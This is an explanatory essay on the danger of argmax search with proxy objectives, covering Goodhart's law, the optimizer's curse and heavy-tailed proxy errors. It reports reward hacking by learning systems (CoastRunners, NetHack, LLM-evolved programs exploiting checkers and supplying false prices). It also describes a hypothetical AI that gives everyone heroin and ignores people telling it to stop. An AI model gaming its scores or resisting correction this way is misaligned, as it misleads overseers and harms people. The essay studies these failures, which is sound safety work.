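# Why argmax search over very large option spaces is dangerous, and how the danger can be reduced

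## What argmax search is and why it might be dangerous

In mathematics, the *argmax* of a function is the input at which the function takes its largest value. As a rule for making decisions it means scoring every option and taking the one with the highest score:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a \in A} f(a),$$

where $A$ is the set of options and $f$ is the score. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, observe that most optimisation is some variant of this rule. Chess programs approximate it, and so do language models that write several answers and submit the one that scores best.

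When the score measures exactly what the chooser cares about, a wide search should never do worse than a narrow one, because the chooser can ignore any extra option. But when the score is only an approximation, a wider search also finds more of its mistakes, and the winner may be the option whose score is most wrong. AI safety researchers worry about this because AI systems search enormous sets of options, and people can usually give them only approximate scores.

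### The terms, and a hotel booking

Booking a hotel online shows the parts of the problem on a small scale. The hotels with a free room are the *option space*, the set of all outputs, actions or plans a search can choose from. The guest's *true objective* is a good night at a fair price, but people can seldom write down or measure a true objective in full. The booking site instead offers an average rating, which is a *proxy*, a measurable objective that stands in for the true one. The *evaluator* is whatever computes the proxy, in this case the site's formula and the earlier guests who gave the ratings. In AI, the evaluator may be a test suite, a human judge or a reward model, which is a neural network trained to predict human ratings. A guest who sorts the list by rating and books the top hotel is taking the argmax.

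The *proxy error* of an option is its proxy score minus its true value. A hotel rated 4.9 that deserves 4.2 has a proxy error of +0.7. The *base distribution* gives the probability of each option turning up if nobody selects for score. For the hotel guest, it might be how often people on the same kind of trip stay in each hotel. For a language model, it is the model's distribution over answers before anyone ranks them.

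### A traveller whose plans get worse

*Don't Over-Optimize Things* (Cotton-Barratt, 2022) tells a deliberately exaggerated story about too much searching. Alice, an executive, is going to be late getting from one meeting to another in a nearby city. She tells her assistant Bob to get her there as fast as possible, expecting him to compare the taxi with the train. Bob finds that the taxi takes about 90 minutes and the train about 100, including the wait and the journeys at each end, but he keeps looking. A helicopter that lands on the hotel roof would cut the trip to 65 minutes, and a driver willing to break the speed limit could do it door to door in 60. Combining the speeding driver with the helicopter would take 57 minutes, or under 55 if the helicopter takes off from the nearest open ground. By the end Bob is considering a private jet that uses a cleared street as a runway, and a skydiving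 instructor to land Alice on the roof.

All of Bob's time estimates may be correct. The proxy error comes from what a count of minutes leaves out, mainly cost and danger, so more accurate estimates would not have helped. The gains also shrink as the search goes on. Switching from the taxi to the helicopter saves 25 minutes, while the later refinements save five, then three, then a little over two, and each has downsides that the score doesn't count.

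Cotton-Barratt also points out that Bob thought of taxis and trains first because they are common, and that they are common because they usually serve travellers well. The base distribution therefore contained information about the true objective that the proxy lacked, and Bob lost some of that information each time he moved on to a stranger plan.

### How fast option spaces grow

Bob looked at fewer than ten plans. Software can have far more to choose from, because the number of possible plans multiplies with each step. An agent that can take any of 10 actions at each of 20 steps has $10^{20}$ possible plans, and a computer that scored a billion of them every second would take about 3,000 years to finish.

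Text grows faster still. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) puts the typical vocabulary at tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. With $K$ possible tokens at each of $L$ positions there are $K^{L}$ possible texts. For a vocabulary of 50,000 and a text of 200 tokens, which is a longish paragraph, that comes to

$$50{,}000^{200} \approx 10^{940}.$$

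Claude Shannon's classic lower estimate for the number of possible chess games is $10^{120}$, which is far smaller than $10^{940}$, the number of texts. Nearly all of these texts are gibberish, and a language model's base distribution gives them almost no probability, so a few draws from the model will look ordinary. Nothing keeps a search based only on the score among ordinary texts.

### The ideal and the procedures that approximate it

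Nobody can score $10^{940}$ texts, so exhaustive argmax is an idealisation. Its purest form is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an agent that learns about an unknown environment while acting in it. At step $k$ of a life that ends at step $m$, AIXI chooses the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

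$a$, $o$ and $r$ stand for actions, observations and rewards. Each $q$ is a computer program that might be the environment, $U$ is the universal computer that runs it, and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so simpler environments get more weight. From left to right, the formula alternates between taking the best action and averaging over what the environment might send back, until the last step. As Demski and Garrabrant note, no computer can carry out this calculation, even in principle. Brute-force plan search is a less demanding ideal. It lists every sequence of actions, predicts the result of each, scores the predictions and executes the sequence with the highest score. Even the small example above would need $10^{20}$ predictions.

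Real systems find high-scoring options without checking every one. The simplest method is *best-of-n*, which draws $n$ options from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) describes it as a standard way to align a language model's answers at the time of use. Tree search, used in chess and Go programs, builds plans one move at a time and mostly explores the promising branches. Evolutionary search scores a population of candidates, keeps the best, alters them and scores again. In reinforcement learning, a system acts by trial and error, and training makes the behaviour that earned high reward more likely.

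These methods often miss the highest-scoring option. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that training in particular always falls short of its stated objective, because the model cannot represent every function, learns from a finite sample and stops before it reaches the optimum. This makes the danger smaller than with exhaustive argmax, but does not remove it. According to *Goodhart's Curse*, an article in Arbital's encyclopedia on AI alignment, a method that climbs step by step towards higher scores still selects from a space it never lists, and still amplifies upward errors in the score.

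### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart described the underlying problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. He wrote that any pattern in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can cause this collapse.

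In the *regressional* case, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for noise. A basketball team that drafts players by height alone will get fairly good players, but they will be worse than it expected. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no inexact measure can avoid it. In the *extremal* case, selection reaches a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, an instrument that measures wind may read too low when the wind is stronger than it was designed for. Bob's later plans are another example, because a faster journey is usually better among ordinary journeys, but this stopped being true among journeys of under an hour.

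*Causal* failures come from acting on the proxy directly. People carry umbrellas when it rains, but carrying an umbrella does not make it rain. *Adversarial* failures involve another party with different aims. In a story that may be a legend, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

According to Demski and Garrabrant, the mechanisms tend to appear in order as optimisation increases: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. A designer who has dealt with noise may therefore not yet have seen the other three. They also argue that a large and sufficiently rich space is bound to contain some options that themselves carry out adversarial strategies, so a search can find an adversary that nobody put there.

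### The argument in five premises

The case against argmax over very large spaces rests on five claims.

1. The objective is a proxy, and its scores contain errors.
2. A large option space contains options with large errors in their favour.
3. Taking the argmax selects those options.
4. Those options are bad, and not merely worth less than their scores.
5. Designers cannot remove all the errors before the search begins.

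If all five hold, a thorough search will return a bad option with an excellent score. If only the first three hold, the chooser gets a decent option, but not as good as expected. If the last were false, designers could repair the score first and then search as thoroughly as they liked.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of machine-learning systems that surprised their makers, gives two reasons for using a proxy. Some aims, such as a suitably polite tone, are hard to specify precisely. Others are clear but rarely achieved. In the computer game NetHack, the goal is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and carry it out, but learning agents succeed so seldom that a reward for this alone gives them nothing to learn from. Designers commonly reward the game score instead. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early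 levels and killed monsters. A learned evaluator adds further errors because its developers have only a finite sample to train it on. Maier and colleagues expect some of those errors to persist however large models and datasets become.

A large space can contain wildly overrated options. In an experiment that Dharna and colleagues recount, Bird and Layzell had an evolutionary algorithm wire up transistors in search of a circuit that would oscillate steadily 25,000 times a second. They withheld the capacitors that an engineer would normally use. The algorithm produced a circuit with a near-perfect score, but the circuit was a radio receiver. Its tracks picked up signals from nearby computers, and these signals stayed stable for the two milliseconds over which the scoring function sampled them. Size alone does not guarantee such results, however. Arbital lists conditions under which one can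 reason well about a large space, including that the estimates are very precise and that the best options' real advantage exceeds the uncertainty in the estimates.

The third premise is close to arithmetic. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the limiting case, in which several evaluators with the same bias judge a single item and the highest judgement always has the largest error. When options differ in real quality, the winner is chosen partly on merit and partly because of error. In one recent experiment, the winner's lead was due almost entirely to error. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, examined searches in which a language model repeatedly edits the best programs found so far. For the task of scheduling 300 transactions, each search method produced 8,000 candidates. The best program scored five times as high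 as a baseline of independently sampled programs, although it placed only 3 of the 300 transactions. In the worst run, the top 69 distinct programs all used the same exploit. When Oved and colleagues gave credit only to programs that placed every transaction, the fivefold advantage shrank to 2 per cent.

The step from overrated to bad is the most open to dispute. The transaction schedule was useless, and so was the strategy of a boat in the racing game CoastRunners, another case that Dharna and colleagues describe. The reward was the game score, which included points for hitting targets along the course. After training, the boat circled in a lagoon and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire and did not finish the race, but it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

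But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against concluding that every proxy becomes harmful or that stronger optimisation always lowers the true result. Arbital credits Garrabrant with a simple counterexample. Suppose score and true value are positively correlated and jointly follow a normal distribution, the two-dimensional version of the bell curve. The top-scoring option will then be worth less than its score suggests, but it will probably still be worth a great deal, and choosing it is the best policy available. A top-scoring option can also look strange and still be good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts at first took for an operator's mistake but that proved brilliant. AlphaGo's makers wanted it to win and had trained it to do so, so even an odd move had a good chance of being good if it scored well.

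Attempts to patch errors beforehand have a discouraging record. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which Baker and colleagues trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena. The hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever, so the researchers enclosed the arena. Later the seekers learned to climb onto boxes and ride them to the hiders' shelter, and the hiders learned to push ramps out through the arena walls. Oved and colleagues found that their own checks also missed errors. On a task about the cost of sending data across a network, some programs passed the coverage check by delivering all the data, but supplied false prices for the connections. Rerunning the programs reproduced the false result, and only a comparison with the real network exposed it.

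There are also theoretical reasons for pessimism. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) concludes that a proxy would need an astronomical number of bits for a sufficiently capable maximiser to optimise it safely. According to Arbital, people also have to define any rule for correcting the score, and the same search can find errors in that rule. Some tasks avoid this problem. Two of the five tasks in Oved and colleagues' experiment were geometry problems whose scorers validated the output, and no exploit won on either. A program can check completely whether the circles in a packing overlap, but nobody has a comparable check for whether a long plan is good for the people it affects.

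## Why picking the highest estimate favours errors

An evaluator's estimates can be right on average for every option and still mislead anyone who always picks the option with the highest estimate. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. It is the mathematical basis for the third premise, that taking the argmax selects options with large errors in their favour.

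### Three projects worth nothing

Suppose a company is choosing between three projects, each worth 0. Its analysts estimate the value of each project independently. Their estimates are *unbiased*, meaning the errors average zero, and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Any single estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. But the company picks the project with the highest estimate, and that estimate is too low only when all three are, which happens one time in eight. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the company overestimates the value of the project it picks by 0.85 on average.

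*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints Smith and Winkler's examples and derives the distribution of the highest estimate. If each estimate is at most $v$ with probability $F(v)$, then $k$ independent estimates are all at most $v$ with probability $F(v)^k$. This probability shrinks as $k$ grows, so the highest estimate tends to rise.

| Number of options, $k$ | Average winning estimate | $\sqrt{2 \ln k}$ |
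|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 |

The last column is a common approximation. Hu and Tang (2026) caution in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that it holds only for large $k$, and even at a million options it is about 8 per cent too high. It still shows how slowly the overestimate grows. Going from a thousand options to a million adds only 1.6 standard deviations.

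The curse does not depend on the normal distribution, or on the options being equally good. Ben-Haim gives a short proof that needs only unbiased estimates. Write $v$ for a true value and $\hat v$ for its estimate. Let $i$ be the option with the highest estimate and $j$ the option that is truly best. Then

$$\hat v_i - v_i \;\ge\; \hat v_i - v_j \;\ge\; \hat v_j - v_j.$$

The first step holds because $j$ is worth at least as much as $i$, and the second because $i$'s estimate is at least as high as $j$'s. The right side is the error of one particular option, which averages zero, so the left side, the chooser's disappointment, averages zero or more.

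Real differences between the options make the disappointment smaller. If the three projects are worth −1, 0 and 1, the company picks the best one 73 per cent of the time and its average disappointment is 0.54. If they are worth −3, 0 and 3, the figures are 98 per cent and 0.07. These numbers come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction of a simulation error in the original paper, which had put the average disappointment in the first case at 0.22.

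Errors that the estimates share also do less harm. Two plans for developing an oil field may both rely on the same guess about how much oil is there. If the guess is too high, both plans look better than they are, but the error doesn't favour one over the other.

### An overrated winner can still be the best choice

The essay *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* gives a version of Garrabrant's bell-curve counterexample in which true values and errors both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. True value and error contribute equally to a high estimate, so an option's true value is on average half its estimate. The best-looking of 1,000 options will have an estimate of about 4.6 and a true value of about 2.3.

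That is a large disappointment, but a random pick would be worth 0. The option with the highest estimate is still the best choice because the chooser should halve every estimate, which doesn't change their order.

Hu and Tang studied systems that improve themselves, measuring both how much they really improved and how much their scores exaggerated the improvement. They had language models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by type. After each round, the system kept the best rewrite if it scored higher than the current instruction on a small set of test questions. Hu and Tang then measured accuracy on 600 questions not used in the selection. With 16 test questions, the final instruction's score was 13 to 20 percentage points above its accuracy on the 600. With 256 test questions, which make each estimate less noisy, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

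The same pattern appeared in GEPA, an existing program for improving instructions. When GEPA selected on 16 questions, its own scores implied a gain of 38.8 points on the question-sorting task, but the real gain was 19.2, which was still large. On school mathematics problems, where the model already scored 95 per cent and had little room to improve, GEPA's scores implied a gain of 6.2 points for a program that was really 0.9 points worse.

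### When some estimates are noisier than others

Things change when the evaluator judges some options less precisely than others. The alignment researcher Alex Turner illustrates this with a raffle whose winner chooses a prize. One prize is a book worth 10, which the winner estimates with a standard deviation of 1. The other $n$ prizes are widgets worth 1 each, which the winner estimates with a standard deviation of 4. All the estimates are unbiased.

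To keep the arithmetic simple, take the estimate for the book as exactly 10. A widget then beats the book if its estimate is more than 9 too high, which is 2.25 standard deviations. For a single widget the probability is 1.22 per cent. The probability that at least one of $n$ widgets does so is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0122)^n.$$

| Widgets on offer | Chance that a widget wins | Average true value of the chosen prize |
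|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9.9 |
| 10 | 12% | 9.0 |
| 57 | 50% | 5.5 |
| 100 | 71% | 3.6 |
| 500 | 99.8% | 1.0 |

Each extra widget makes the raffle winner worse off on average, although the book is unchanged. With equal noise, a very high estimate was good evidence of a good option, but here it is evidence that the option's estimate is noisy. An estimate of 20 would require an error of 10 standard deviations for the book but under 5 for a widget, so it is around $10^{16}$ times as likely to come from any given widget as from the book.

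Picking the highest estimate can favour errors even in a short list if some estimates are much noisier than others. Arbital's article on Goodhart's curse gives an example with five actions worth 10 each, estimated with a standard deviation of 2, and five worth −20 each, estimated with a standard deviation of 100. One of the bad actions has the highest estimate about 90 per cent of the time. Taking the argmax therefore yields about −17 on average, compared with −5 for choosing at random.

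Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a general version of this result for best-of-n. They assume that true values lie within fixed limits, and that the errors are normal, with a size that depends on the option's true value. As $n$ grows, the true value of the chosen option approaches the value at which the errors are largest. If the evaluator is noisiest about poor options, best-of-n ends up choosing them and does worse than a random draw. Simulations gave the same result. In one of the failing cases the evaluator still had a rank accuracy of 83 per cent, so a developer who checked only how well it ordered typical options could have missed the problem.

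### Shrinking each estimate towards its prior mean

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat an estimate as evidence about an option's value, and to combine it with what the chooser knew beforehand. Suppose that before seeing the estimate, the chooser believes that option $i$ has a value drawn from a normal distribution with mean $m_i$ and standard deviation $\tau_i$. This belief is the *prior*. The estimate $\hat v_i$ equals the true value plus normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma_i$. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of a true value $v$, given the estimate, is proportional to

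$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(v - m_i)^2}{2\tau_i^2} - \frac{(\hat v_i - v)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right).$$

This is another normal distribution, so its mean is also its peak. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives

$$E[v_i \mid \hat v_i] = m_i + b_i(\hat v_i - m_i), \qquad b_i = \frac{\tau_i^2}{\tau_i^2 + \sigma_i^2}.$$

The factor $b_i$ lies between 0 and 1, and the formula pulls each estimate towards its prior mean. A precise estimate barely changes, while a very noisy one moves almost all the way to the prior mean. *SAGE* (2026), which describes a method for improving prompts, uses the same formula to correct the reported gain of each winning prompt.

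Suppose the raffle winner knows from earlier raffles that prizes are worth 2 on average, with a standard deviation of 4. For the book, $b$ is 16/17, so its estimate falls from 10 to about 9.5. For a widget, $b$ is 1/2, so an estimate of 12 falls to 7. To beat the book, a widget now needs an original estimate above 17, four standard deviations above its true worth. It would take about 23,000 widgets, instead of 57, for one of them to win half the time.

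If the prior and the noise levels are right, the remedy removes the curse completely. The analysts' estimates were unbiased for a given true value, but the chooser doesn't know the true value. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay on the remedy, recommends ranking the options by their corrected values. An option's corrected value is the average of its possible true values, weighted by how probable each is given the estimates the chooser has seen. Picking the highest corrected value adds no bias, because the calculation already includes the chooser's information.

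### The correction can contain errors too

Even after the correction, a widget wins if the raffle is large enough, because the prior is wrong. It allows the widgets' values to vary widely, when in fact each is worth exactly 1. Someone who knew this would ignore the widget estimates and take the book, however many widgets there were.

A mistake about the noise does more damage. If the winner wrongly believes that the widget estimates are as precise as the estimate for the book, all the estimates shrink by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change and 57 widgets are again enough.

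Mistakes about only some of the options are also dangerous, because the search tends to pick those options. Suppose the winner uses the right noise level for 900 of 1,000 widgets but wrongly treats the other 100 as precise. The winner will choose one of those 100 about 70 per cent of the time. The other 900 together would beat the book less than 3 per cent of the time. The search now selects for noise that the winner does not know about, rather than for noise in general.

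In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski withdraws his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning solves the regressional form of Goodhart's law. The derivation of that claim assumes that the prior is objectively correct. Demski thinks even the weaker assumption of *realizability*, that at least one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true, is unrealistic, because the agent is a small part of a world more complicated than any model it could hold.

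He puts more trust in *calibration*, comparing past estimates with outcomes and correcting any systematic gap. But calibration offers little protection at the extreme scores that a wide search returns, because the agent has rarely met such scores. An *AISC team report* from AI Safety Camp, a research programme, adds that the best-looking actions usually lie far from those on which designers have data. The correction thus depends most on the prior where there is least evidence to check it. Pessimism, which scores uncertain options below their expected value, also needs trustworthy estimates of uncertainty.

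Hu and Tang's experiments illustrate the practical difficulty. They estimated a prior from pilot runs and had the system accept a rewrite only if its corrected gain was positive. Over whole runs with 16 test questions, this rule finished 2.1 points below keeping whatever scored best, although the difference could have been due to chance. It did significantly worse on the mathematics problems, where the prior came from a single pilot run.

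### Goodhart's curse

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, extended the argument from mistakes in measuring something well defined to mistakes in defining the objective. He combined the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law and called the result *Goodhart's curse*. Let $V$ be the true objective and $U$ the proxy that people give to an AI. Even if $U$ is right on average across all plans, a search for the highest $U$ will favour plans for which $U$ exceeds $V$.

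More evidence reduces a measurement error but may leave a definition error unchanged. Arbital gives the example of an AI whose formal objective refers to human brains in some particular way. While the AI knows little about brains, it treats people's objections as evidence about its objective, and it stops when they tell it to. Later it scans a brain in detail and concludes that the objective, as written, is best served by giving everyone heroin. It is now certain about the objective, so it learns nothing new when people tell it to stop. The result harms people but does not disappoint the AI, which gets exactly the $U$ it predicted.

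Demski doubts that giving the AI several candidate objectives, each with a probability, is enough. If the AI gives the correct objective a weight of 40 per cent, a plan that is terrible by that objective can still rank highest if it does very well by the others. He acknowledges that plausible candidates will tend to overlap, since people would have chosen them all for fitting the same evidence, and that this should make the worst case less bad.

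Turner argues that Goodhart's curse, in its strongest form, proves too much. He cares about his brother and only imperfectly understands what his brother values, yet he does not expect to ruin his brother's life by becoming more intelligent. He grants that if he rated a trillion trillion plans for improving himself and adopted the highest-rated one, the result might well be worse than doing nothing. But he already knows that this is a foolish way to choose, so he wouldn't use it. This is a good reply to the claim that any imperfect motive leads to disaster, but it does not refute the case against argmax over a huge space.

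### How selection amplifies rare errors

Garrabrant puts the point about scale most simply in *Optimization Amplifies*. Draw one number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The chance that it exceeds 4 is about 0.003 per cent (the essay's figure of 0.006 per cent counts both tails). Draw a million numbers and keep the largest, and it will almost certainly exceed 4. In general, if each option has an independent probability $p$ of containing some flaw, at least one of $n$ options contains it with probability

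$$1 - (1 - p)^n \approx 1 - e^{-pn}.$$

A flaw that affects one option in a million is negligible in a single random draw, but a search over three million options will include at least one flawed option about 95 per cent of the time. If the flaw raises that option's score above that of every sound option, argmax will select it.

Small mistakes in the objective can have large effects. If we draw ten random numbers between 0 and 1 and select the one furthest from 0.499, it is about equally likely to be near 0 or near 1, and measuring from 0.501 instead makes almost no difference. With 10,000 numbers, that change of 0.002 matters a great deal, because the selected number is almost certain to be near 1 when we measure from 0.499 and near 0 when we measure from 0.501.

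Garrabrant concludes that strong optimisation requires a mathematician's precision, because an approximately correct objective no longer ensures an approximately correct result. However, his examples depend on the search reaching the extremes, and the first also depends on the large numbers being the harmful ones.

### Disappointed, but not necessarily worse off

Many statisticians would object that none of this makes optimising a mistake. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, attributes the curse to the forecast, since the optimiser may be making good decisions and merely expecting too much from them. In the example with projects worth −1, 0 and 1, the company overestimates the project it picks by 0.54 on average, but that project is still worth at least 0.65 on average, compared with 0 for a random pick. A system that ranked the options in the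 same order without estimating their values would make the same choices and could not overestimate them.

*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates the overestimate of the winner from *regret*, the value lost by not choosing the best option. Suppose treatment A is worth 10 and treatment B is worth 8, but a trial estimates them at 9 and 11. Someone who picks B overestimates it by 3 and has a regret of 2. Lowering B's estimate towards its true value would reduce the overestimate, but it would reduce the regret only if it changed the choice to A. In the paper's simulations, choosing by the uncorrected estimates gave the lowest regret whenever the treatments really differed.

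The accuracy of a forecast also matters when someone relies on it. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined 55 papers on data-driven decisions in *Management Science* and found that all but two evaluated their proposed policies with a method prone to this kind of overestimation. A manager who trusts such an estimate may pay more for a policy than it returns.

The forecast also affects the choice whenever one alternative has a known value. Suppose the company has 1,000 projects, all worth 0 before costs, and running any of them costs 2. The highest estimate will be about 3.2, so the company runs that project and loses 2, when it could have avoided the loss by doing nothing. Doing nothing is like the book in Turner's raffle, because its value is known more precisely than the values of the projects.

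Auctions are similar because a bidder can always stay out. *Decision System Engineering* cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8, in which the average winning bid was $10.01. In other auction experiments, groups of three or four bidders made some profit, while groups of six or seven lost money.

The objection is therefore right when the evaluator is equally reliable about all the options, at least if its errors are normally distributed and independent of quality. The chooser should then discount the winner's score but still choose the winner. The objection fails when the evaluator is much less reliable about some options than others. This is the more likely case in a very large option space, because the evaluator will have been built and tested on ordinary options, and most of the options in the space are unusual. Whether harder selection then lowers the true quality of the chosen option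 also depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

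## When selecting harder makes the true outcome worse

The fourth premise, that the options a thorough search returns are actually bad, needs its own argument because an overrated winner can still be the best option available. For some kinds of error, the premise is false no matter how wide the search is. For others, the winner's true value rises at first and then falls as the search widens, which can happen even when the proxy contains no noise.

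Selecting harder helps on average when each option's true value $V$ and proxy error $X$ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variances $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_X^2$. By the shrinkage formula from the previous section, an option's expected true value is its score times $\sigma_V^2/(\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2)$. This fraction is always positive, so a higher score always means a higher expected true value. When both variances are 1, as in the earlier example, the fraction is 1/2, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 options is worth about 2.3 on average. A much worse evaluator makes the gains smaller but doesn't eliminate them. If the errors have three times the standard deviation of the true values, the fraction is 1/10, and the winner is worth 1.02 on average among 1,000 options and 1.54 among a million.

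Thomas and Kwa (2023) start from this model in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* and find it too optimistic. Extreme values of a normal distribution become rare unusually fast, and Thomas and Kwa warn that many real quantities don't behave this way.

### One badly overrated option in a thousand

Suppose the true values are still normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the evaluator is exactly right about 999 options in every 1,000. It overrates the other option by 100 points, whether it is good or bad. This evaluator would look excellent in an ordinary test, because it ranks 99.9 per cent of random pairs correctly.

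| Options searched | Chance of at least one overrated option | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 11.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 64.6 | 1.4 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 95.9 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 101.5 | 1.5 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 102.5 | 2.5 |

Up to about 150 options, a wider search mostly finds better options. Beyond that, it is increasingly likely to include an overrated option that outscores all the others. A single overrated option is no better on average than a random draw, so its average value is 0. The winner's score rises all the way down the table, so the dip in true value can't be detected from the score.

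The outcome recovers at the bottom of the table because every overrated option gets the same bonus. Among 100,000 options, about 100 have the bonus, so true value decides which of them wins. From there on, the search is very inefficient but not harmful, since it does as well as an error-free search of a thousandth as many options.

Other assumptions give a worse result. If the overrated options are worth 3 points less than the others on average, a search of 3,000 options returns a winner worth about −2, and even a search of 100,000 returns one worth −0.5. If the bonuses vary in size, a wider search keeps finding bigger ones, and the winner's true value then depends on how quickly bonuses become rarer as they get larger.

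### Heavy-tailed errors

An error is *heavy-tailed* if its extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially. Thomas and Kwa explain why this matters by considering how an option is most likely to reach a very high score. Suppose value and error must add up to 10. If both have a probability density proportional to $e^{-x^2}$, the exponents sum to −50 for a 5–5 split and −100 for a 10–0 split, so the even split is far more likely. If both densities are proportional to $e^{-\sqrt{x}}$, the sums are about −4.5 and −3.2, so the 10–0 split is more likely. In this second case, a very high score comes almost entirely from value or almost entirely from error, and nearly always from error if error has the heavier tail.

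Their main theorem assumes that $V$ and $X$ are independent and that $V$ has a finite average. It also assumes that $X$ is *subexponential*, a slightly stronger condition than having a heavy tail, and that the tail of $V$ is lighter than that of $X$ by more than a linear factor. Then

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} E[V \mid V + X \ge t] = E[V].$$

In words, the options with extremely high scores are worth no more on average than options picked at random.

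The proof relies on a heavy tail being nearly flat far from the centre. Suppose the probability of an error larger than $x$ is $x^{-3}$, and compare an option worth 1 with an option worth 0. To score at least 10, the better option needs an error of 9 and the worse one an error of 10, which makes the better option 37 per cent more likely to reach the threshold. At a threshold of 100 its advantage is 3 per cent, and at 1,000 it is 0.3 per cent. In the limit, both options are equally likely to reach the threshold, so selection no longer favours the better one. The rest of the proof shows that options with extreme true values, or with value and error both fairly large, are too rare to change the average.

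With normal errors, the advantage grows instead. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, an option worth 1 is about 15,000 times as likely to reach a score of 10 as an option worth 0. Thomas and Kwa's second theorem shows that harder selection raises the expected true value without limit if the error's tail is lighter than exponential, as a normal tail is, and true value has no upper limit.

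When errors are heavy-tailed, expected true value can rise with the selection threshold at first and then sink back to the average. This happens, for example, when the density of true value falls off like $e^{-v^{0.8}}$ and that of the error like $e^{-2\sqrt{x}}$. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that heavy-tailed errors also defeat training that penalises a model for moving away from its starting point.

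In the comments on the 2023 essay, a reader objects to the word "catastrophic" because ending up where one started is not a catastrophe. Thomas and Kwa reply that they took the word from "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network loses one skill while learning another. They add that alignment training that leaves a language model no better than before is a bad result for its developer.

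If value and error are independent, selecting for high scores may achieve little, but on average it can't produce a lower true value than a random draw. For any given error, an option passes the threshold only if its true value is high enough, and excluding the lower values can't lower the average.

### How the ranking reverses among the top scores

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, measure the correlation between proxy score and goal among the options whose proxy scores are in the top fraction $\alpha$. They call the Goodhart effect *weak* if this correlation goes to zero as $\alpha$ shrinks, and *strong* if it becomes negative.

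Even normal errors produce the weak effect, but if the error's standard deviation is a tenth of the goal's, the correlation stays clearly positive until the selection is stricter than about one in $5 \times 10^{21}$. The goal's expected value keeps rising even after that.

The strong effect appears when the goal has a fixed range, say 0 to 1, and the error follows a power law, so that the probability of an error above $x$ falls as a fixed power of $x$. With the earlier power of −3, errors above $x$ average $1.5x$. Suppose an option must score at least 10 to pass. An option worth 1 then needs an error of at least 9, so if it passes, its error averages 13.5 and its score 14.5. An option worth 0 needs an error of at least 10, so if it passes, its score averages 15. Good options are still slightly more likely to pass, but among those that pass, the worse ones tend to score higher. In El-Mhamdi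 and Hoang's example, the expected goal rises as selection gets stricter, then drops sharply, and finally returns to where it was with no selection.

They derive a rough stopping rule from this case. If score and goal have a correlation of $\rho$ across all options, selecting a smaller fraction than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2} - 1}$ may be counterproductive. This threshold is about half the options for a correlation of 0.9, and 14 per cent for 0.99. Safely taking the top 1 per cent would need a correlation of 0.99995.

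These numbers depend heavily on the assumed distributions. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give the goal a power-law tail, thinner than the error's, the harm begins only at a selection of about one in 4 million. Under the stopping rule, it would have begun at one in 256.

### Errors that depend on quality

All of these results assume that the error is independent of the option's quality. A review posted under Thomas and Kwa's essay calls this implausible. Smiling faces are ordinarily a good sign of happy people, but not in a world full of lifelike dummies, and adding random noise does not capture that kind of failure. Thomas and Kwa also expect the assumption to fail, because complicated plans are likely to have larger effects and are also harder to judge.

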